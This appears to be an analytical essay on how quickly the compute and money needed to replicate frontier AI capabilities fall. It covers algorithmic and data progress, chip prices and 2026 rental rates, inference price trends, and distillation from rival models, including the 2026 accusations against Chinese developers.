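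The choice of baseline matters greatly for a follower. A modern Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year just because developers keep using more compute, but its efficiency relative to an older Transformer that scales equally well does not rise. A follower's baseline is the recipe the leader used, and leaders have used Transformers for years. The switch from LSTMs can therefore help explain the estimated rate of about 3× a year from 2012 to 2023, but it cannot explain why the compute needed to match a 2023 model has since fallen about 10× a year.

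Newer scale-dependent methods might explain part of that fall. One candidate is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant 2× efficiency gain, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. Another candidate is reinforcement learning, because a model can learn from its successful attempts only if it sometimes succeeds, and a small model may almost never succeed at a hard task. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at scale, but knows of no experiment that settles the question.

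### Better data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the gains come from training data. Its main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to benchmark tasks. Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

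This argument was based on experience, and its example is confounded because Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on much more text. Millidge suggested a better test, in which old and new recipes are trained on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports such an experiment. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

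At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold compared with the data from 2019. The newest recipe, OLMo-2, reduced it 3.7-fold compared with GPT-2's. Upgrading both at once reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year, which is far less than the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains multiplied.

Most of the datasets were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so much of the gain came from better filtering. Filtering helps most when compute is scarce. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters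 upwards, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five, because the larger models could learn something useful even from poor text. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text could outperform filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time, though it helps small developers more.

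The experiment with yearly recipes and datasets did not include synthetic text or examples written by paid experts, the two data sources most important to Millidge's argument, so it probably understates how much data has improved recent models. It may also understate the recipes' contribution, since many of them were designed to keep very large training runs stable, which brings no benefit at 10^19 FLOP.

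Millidge's explanation is compatible with the LSTM experiments because the two concern different measures of performance. Training on a million mathematics problems can greatly improve a model's mathematics scores while barely improving its predictions of ordinary web text. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one of Gundlach's co-authors stressed that their paper measured only loss and did not establish how much of the improvement in capabilities came from better data.

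### What counts as algorithmic progress

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, separates the different changes that people call algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Kind of change | Example | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
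| Handling long inputs | Versions of the Transformer that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Fitting software to chips | Faster code for the same calculation | 3× to 20× for a given setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text | Important, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, tools, images | Not expressed as efficiency |

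Faster code makes a training run cheaper but doesn't reduce the FLOP it uses, so it doesn't add to catch-up progress measured in compute. Much of this work only keeps the chips in larger clusters as fully used as they were in smaller ones. Reinforcement learning does add to catch-up progress, even though it is in the last row. As one commenter objected, a small model trained this way can match a much larger one that has had only pre-training.

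Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, asked readers for corrections. One reader listed more than a dozen methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, drawn from DeepSeek's models and another Chinese model, Kimi K2. Byrnes then raised the estimate for the core learning method from 3–5× to 10×.

The same reader pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. On one benchmark it matched two families of models from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, although its published description contained no obvious trick to explain this. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained it on a collection of books about 20 times larger than the one available to the developers of the other two. The evidence fits either an undisclosed trick or the larger book collection, and either would be something DeepMind had and its competitors lacked.

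As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 2.5× faster code, a 5× gain from better learning methods and an 8× gain from better data. The last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40×, or about 1.7× a year. This split is a guess, but the result is close to the 1.57× a year measured in the experiment with yearly recipes and datasets. At the scale of GPT-2, pre-training has apparently improved much more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

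### Testing the explanations on GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would have to be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe of two models with fairly similar designs.

Part of the puzzle comes from applying a recent rate to earlier years. If efficiency improved 3× a year for the first four years and 10× a year for the last two, the expected gain is 3^4 × 10^2, or 8,100×, which is still a lot to explain.

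The switch to Transformers explains none of it, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The Chinchilla correction could account for nearly 10×, and the mixture-of-experts design for between 2× and 20×. Smaller changes to the model contribute 1.3× according to Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, or 3.7× according to the experiment with yearly recipes. Multiplied together, these gains come to between about 27× and 740×. Including the 12× from better public data raises the range to about 320× to 8,900×.

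The gains account for the total only if each is at the top of its range and none overlap, but the LSTM experiments show that gains do overlap. A million-fold gain looks far too high. Neither explanation is enough alone. Synthetic data and post-training could supply much of what is missing, but nobody has measured their share in this case.

Data also explains some recent progress better than scale-dependent methods do. Those methods become more valuable only as compute grows, but Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

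### Which gains reach followers

How much a follower saves also depends on what the leaders keep secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the performance of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a harder version of the MMLU exam. For the best models, training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a particular low score fell 50-fold, and methods shared across the industry and methods specific to one company contributed about equally to this drop.

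Mertens and colleagues estimate the shared improvement at 7.5-fold over the period, so a follower relying only on common knowledge would have missed much of the 50-fold saving. Individual companies' advantages varied widely. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may largely reflect its data, since it trained its small Phi models on a lot of synthetic text written like textbooks. Mertens and colleagues count such datasets as part of a company's secret sauce.

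If scale-dependent methods drive the savings, followers that already have a lot of compute benefit most. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can use nearly all of these methods, but a university group training models with 10^20 FLOP cannot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some improvements may never spread, because a company keeps its algorithms and data secret or because a method works only with that company's models and hardware.

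If data drives the savings, a follower needs less compute but has to get the data. Filtered public datasets are free and help the smallest developers most. Synthetic text requires a capable model, possibly a rival's. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that followers catch up quickly because they can collect training data from a leader's public service, but cannot extract its training tricks that way. This overstates the difference between data and tricks, because companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their tricks, while leaders keep private the problems and practice environments they buy from experts. A follower that cannot reproduce these with a model has to pay experts to write them again, and cheaper training does not reduce that cost.

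## Cheaper chips, cheaper inference and the price in money

The cost of a follower's training run depends on the price of computation as well as the amount the run needs. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI divided the total peak speed of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance rose about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, doubling every 1.7 years. An Epoch AI study of earlier chips found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, or rose about 40% a year, for chips typically used in machine-learning research.

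Chip performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures use theoretical peak speeds and purchase prices. They leave out electricity and cooling, as does a similar series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

The cost of a training run is its compute divided by the operations a dollar buys, so the gains from better chips and from catch-up progress multiply. If the compute needed falls 10× a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations each year, the cost falls 14.9× a year. The table applies this calculation to the $22 million run of 10^25 FLOP. Because the two factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

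| Catch-up progress per year | Fall in cost per year, with better chips | Cost after two years, same chips | Cost after two years, better chips | Share of the fall due to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.5× | $2.4 million | $1.1 million | 27% |
| 10× | 15× | $220,000 | $100,000 | 15% |
| 50× | 75× | $9,000 | $4,000 | 9% |

### Rents rose in 2026

The calculation assumes that companies selling or renting out the chips pass the improvement on to their customers. In 2026 demand exceeded supply, and the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose instead of falling with age as it normally would. The price of a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips for hire without a long contract had sold out. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that companies unable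 to get newer chips were returning to the H100, and that its hourly rent had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

These prices come from different kinds of contract. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 an hour for actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised rate. Still, every series points to higher rents than in late 2025. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800 in the earlier example, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $19 million at $1.70 an hour and $31 million at $2.74.

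Renting newer chips did little to lower the cost of computing. In September the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, slightly more than twice the price of an H100. Its peak speed is also a little over twice as high, so a dollar of rent bought only about a tenth more arithmetic, and most of the benefit of the better chip went to its owner.

The shortage may be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 on 28 November, and H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. It is too early to tell whether rents have resumed their earlier decline.

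### What followers pay without the best chips

American export controls stop Chinese developers from legally buying Nvidia's best chips, so many bought the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, they paid more for the same amount of computation than buyers of the best chips did.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Cost of arithmetic worth $1 on an H100 |
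|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | $3.13 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $0.57 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $0.43 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $0.23 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $0.17 |

A follower restricted to the H20 paid about seven times as much per operation as a buyer of the GB300. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, better methods offset that difference in about ten months. Epoch AI regards prices in restricted markets as especially uncertain, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The figures for Amazon's and Google's chips are what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, so an outsider who rents these chips pays more.

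Some followers get better chips anyway. Trade records are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Others use Chinese chips, though in smaller quantities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

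Besides paying for chips, buyers have to wait for them. In June 2026 the typical wait for an order of 1,000 chips was 12 to 15 months, according to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). A thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks, so a small follower could spend far longer waiting for chips than training on them.

### The price of using a capability

Most people who want a capability pay a company to run a model, or run an open-weight model on rented chips, rather than train one themselves. The price of a fixed level of performance is therefore a second measure of replication cost, and often the more relevant one for anyone with a single task to complete. However, this price also falls when a seller accepts a thinner profit margin.

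Training and running costs are linked. When a developer increases training text in proportion to model size, as is usual, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute needed to generate one token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A recipe that needs a tenth of the training compute would then produce a model that is smaller and needs less compute per token, both by a factor of about 3.2.

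*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first published in November 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how fast the price falls. Artificial Analysis lists current token prices but doesn't publish the old ones in full, so the researchers recovered them from copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. For each model between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the lowest price any provider charged by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark in Epoch AI's tests, which gave the cost of running the whole benchmark. If a provider changed a price, the new price became another data point. GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had 138 data points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, had only 21 data points.

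From these data they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + error

where t is the date in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67 in natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results cover only models that were worth choosing when they appeared, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

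| Benchmark | Annual fall in price, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | Too few models | Too few models |

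The ranges are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a fall of 5× to 10× a year, but the programming data are too thin to rule out rising prices.

The second and third columns separate the causes. Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in that price therefore mostly reflects lower costs rather than shrinking profits. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware leaves about 3× a year for what the paper calls algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

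The paper makes a small error in its hardware step. It assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, but its source reports that performance per dollar rises about 30% a year, which lowers the cost by only 23%. The hardware factor should therefore be 1.30, not 1.43. Correcting it raises the remainder to about 3.6×, while using Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% puts it at 3.1×. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so the remainder would be only about 2.4× if providers had run everything on the newest chips. But providers keep old chips in service, so the true figure is probably closer to 3×.

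The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Across all the open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The 3× rate therefore describes what a careful buyer can get. Tadepalli adopts it as the main estimate of progress in running models but notes that it depends on a small set of open models over a short period. The rate is close to the 3.2× expected from a tenfold yearly fall in training compute, but this may be a coincidence, since that calculation ignores changes in how long models reason.

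### From 9× to 900× a year

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell much faster. It tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that could match a given score on one of six benchmarks. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

Much of the range comes from converting price falls over short periods into yearly rates. Matching GPT-3 on MMLU cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of about 10× a year over almost three years. Matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond cost $6.00 in June 2024 and $0.18 the following February, a 33-fold fall in under eight months. Extrapolated to a full year, the line fitted through the four record-setting models gives a fall of about 400×. The fastest trends all began after January 2024, and when Epoch AI dropped the earlier models,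 the median rate rose to 200× a year.

Prices also fall faster at high levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of a score in the top GPQA range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. The first model to reach a high score tends to be large and expensive, which leaves more room for price cuts, while small models can already reach low scores cheaply.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower overall rate partly to their later starting date and partly to counting all the tokens a model uses. Neither reason fits Epoch AI's results well, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 and that the cost of whole tests fell by a similar amount to the price per token. The largest difference was 200× against 400×, for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example. The remaining explanations are more convincing. *The Price of Progress* includes many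 more models, continues for another nine months and averages over all levels of performance.

### When tokens get cheaper and tasks do not

The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so longer reasoning can cancel out the savings from cheaper tokens. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its per-token analysis for that reason.

The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. On one set of university-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27%. GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, got the same score with 5 million in December, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI. Even if GPT-5.2's price per token had been three times as high, the test would have cost only about a third as much, a saving that a comparison of token prices would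 not show.

Token prices are even less informative when the models compared differ in quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by market tier and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier (a 1.9× fall per year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (1.6×). These declines were slow partly because buyers in each tier were getting better models over time. Flagship prices showed almost no downward trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

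The cost of running the best-scoring model on each of the three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* rose 3× to 18× per year. These estimates depend on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the direction is more reliable than the rate. Costs rose because models became larger and reasoned for longer, which increased computing by more than token prices fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

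Part of the improvement in scores also comes from spending more to run the models. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of the test constant roughly halved the measured rate of progress. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making the models more expensive to run. A follower that matches last year's frontier therefore gets a cheap product, while customers who insist on the best model may pay more every year.

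### How much comes from chips and how much from software

For running models, the estimates in *The Price of Progress* allow a rough split, again on a logarithmic scale.

| Cause of the falling price | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Software and data | 70% | 48% |
| Cheaper hardware | 21% | 15% |
| Faster fall when closed models are included | 9% | 37% |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the last row to competition, but some of it may reflect software progress, because closed developers may also have found efficient methods and kept them secret. The hardware share could be too low for recent agents, which rely heavily on memory and on communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for raw computing capacity. Operations per dollar don't capture that extra improvement,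 so it is counted as software progress in calculations that use them.

Better chips account for about 15% of the fall in training cost if catch-up progress is 10× a year and buyers get the full benefit of new hardware. A follower that rented its chips in 2026 did not get that benefit, because rents were about 60% higher than a year earlier. It would have needed only a tenth of the compute, so even at those rents its final run would have cost roughly a sixth as much as the year before, with all of the saving coming from software and data.

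## Training on a frontier model's outputs

A follower that cannot get enough good training data can have a stronger model write it. This is called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model that learns from its outputs is the student. Frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Distillation is controversial when a follower uses a rival's model as the teacher, which usually breaches the rival's terms of service.

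### From probabilities to text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation in 2015. In their method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and at each point in a text the student's training reduces

loss = −Σ p_i · ln(q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i, q_i is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

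Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a", and the teacher gives "cup" 60%, "mug" 30% and "glass" 5%. If the text continues with "cup", ordinary training only pushes the student towards "cup". Distillation also teaches it that "mug" was half as likely and "glass" much less likely. Each token carries more information, so the student can learn from fewer tokens.

A follower cannot normally do this with a rival's model. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models do not reveal the necessary probabilities. The follower receives only text and trains its student model to predict it in the usual way. Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data", but most people now call this distillation too. The text may be an answer, the reasoning that led to it, or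 a record of a model using software tools to finish a job.

Some forms of distillation are practical only when one company has both models. Meta distilled some Llama 4 models from a much larger model while that model was still being trained, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the larger one. An outsider would have to buy a vast amount of output to do the same.

### Why a teacher saves compute

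The follower starts with its own pre-trained model and a collection of tasks. The teacher can generate many of these tasks, so the follower doesn't have to pay experts to write them.

Having a teacher model solve hard problems replaces a great deal of searching by the weaker model. If a weak model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 5,000 tokens each time, it generates about 5 million tokens for every correct solution. A teacher that writes the same amount per attempt but succeeds 70% of the time generates about 7,000, and if the teacher belongs to a rival, it runs on the rival's chips.

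Next, the follower discards the bad answers, and a teacher can help with this too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, as a grader does in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly harmless work like this, in which a model reads and refines a lot of existing data to produce a few good training tokens.

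Training the student on the result is cheap. To distil R1 into smaller models, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on 4,500 times as many. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over the examples takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about $1,700 at the prices behind the earlier $22 million training run.

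Buying the teacher's tokens can cost far more than that. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives a price per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Four billion tokens would cost $200,000 from Fable 5 and about $3,500 from DeepSeek V4. The larger sum is about 0.14% of the $142 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in nine months of 2025.

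Distillation also gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, because a model trained on a teacher's solutions succeeds often enough to provide correct attempts to reinforce.

### What the students of DeepSeek-R1 learned

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems), and GPQA (PhD-level science questions).

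| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scores 95% as high as its teacher, R1, on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. The GPQA figure overstates how much of R1's ability the student retains, because the questions have four options and guessing earns 25%. The 7B student keeps about half of R1's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5B student keeps about a fifth.

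Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. This is probably because a student model can learn methods for solving mathematics problems from worked examples, while science questions also require facts that a model learns in pre-training and needs enough parameters to store. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones, also often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

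Savings on a single benchmark are therefore a poor guide to the cost of replicating all of a model's abilities. Olmo 3 gives a broader comparison, since it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it reduced the number of training tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

Training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes a sixth of the compute, not counting the compute used to generate the tokens. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. The $22 million training run described earlier takes about 11 million GPU-hours, so the teacher model's share of the work was large. A follower that buys outputs from a rival pays for that work by the token and does not need its own cluster to generate the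 data.

OpenAI's mini models give a rough indication of how much compute distillation can save. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From all this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad set of abilities, but it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth.

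That estimate is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. The R1 table does not show how well the student models did before distillation, and the Olmo 3 comparison combines the effects of several improvements. Distilled models may also be unusually well tuned to benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning still costs the follower compute

In reinforcement learning, a teacher's solutions are a poor substitute for the student's own attempts, because they may contain steps the student would rarely take. The follower has to generate the student's attempts itself, and Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the compute in this stage.

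Reinforcement learning can also work without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pre-trained model using reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to copy. The model learned to reason, though the process was less efficient and the model had some odd habits. When a model succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to work well, its developer can collect the few successes, train on them and try again.

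The harder problems in reinforcement learning are usually finding enough varied tasks, building graders that the model cannot exploit, and keeping the system running efficiently. A teacher model can help write tasks and grade answers, but its solutions alone do not solve these problems. Distillation therefore shortens reinforcement learning but does not replace it, and a shortage of chips still limits a follower.

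### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Lambert assumes each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives the totals in the last column.

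| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google described a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress. By April the US government was making the same accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

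The dispute sharpened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology by distilling Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had followed on 15 July. Several experts also objected that nobody had shown evidence, and that a model's outputs are not under copyright.

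Xian's timetable is too short, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is very little time to pre-train a frontier model, but it could be enough to collect a teacher model's answers and use them in the last stages of training an existing model. Anthropic says that during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The dates are evidence against K3 being simply a copy of Fable 5, but Fable 5's outputs could still have improved it.

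The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest charges on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development and lowered its cost.

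The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but those two teachers came out months after the original R1 and could have contributed only to later versions.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At Fable 5's price, even 4 billion tokens would add only $200,000. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what the American companies spent on building the teacher models. The follower does save that money, but it belongs to the cost of the research programme, which the $5.6 million never covered.

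On 30 September OpenAI joined in, accusing Moonshot by name of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dated the earliest activity to the first week of July. That was at most two weeks before K3 came out, so this campaign probably mattered more for Moonshot's later models.

Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charges lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.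 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

In at least one clear case, an American company has trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so this differs from training on the outputs of a service that forbids it.

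### How much followers owe to it

Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since the company supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Just Security, a law and policy journal, makes the milder claim that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

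In Interconnects, Lambert says he thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. He describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for its next model and probably the work of a small team. The much larger amounts that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens of examples at the corresponding stage. But teacher data is not easy to use, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make the student model worse. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far they trail.

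The judgement about DeepSeek may be a little too confident. Its exchanges with Claude could amount to up to 3.8 billion tokens, almost as many as DeepSeek used to train the small Qwen models on R1's reasoning. A modest amount of data can help a company a lot when its models lack a particular skill. But DeepSeek's models could already reason well by then, and in some of the exchanges Claude only graded answers.

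Worked solutions from human experts are also a plausible substitute for a rival's outputs. American developers already pay for them, and China has plenty of people who could write them. Chinese companies probably prefer to distil because it is faster and much cheaper, but they could hire experts if they lost access to American models. On this view, distillation lowers the cost of replication, but few capabilities depend on it.

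Another explanation for the followers' progress is that a shortage of chips forced them to find better methods. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese developers with making attention about ten times cheaper to compute. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another, and making it cheaper helps most with long texts. This explains low running costs better than it explains how a model learned to write software, so it is compatible with distillation.

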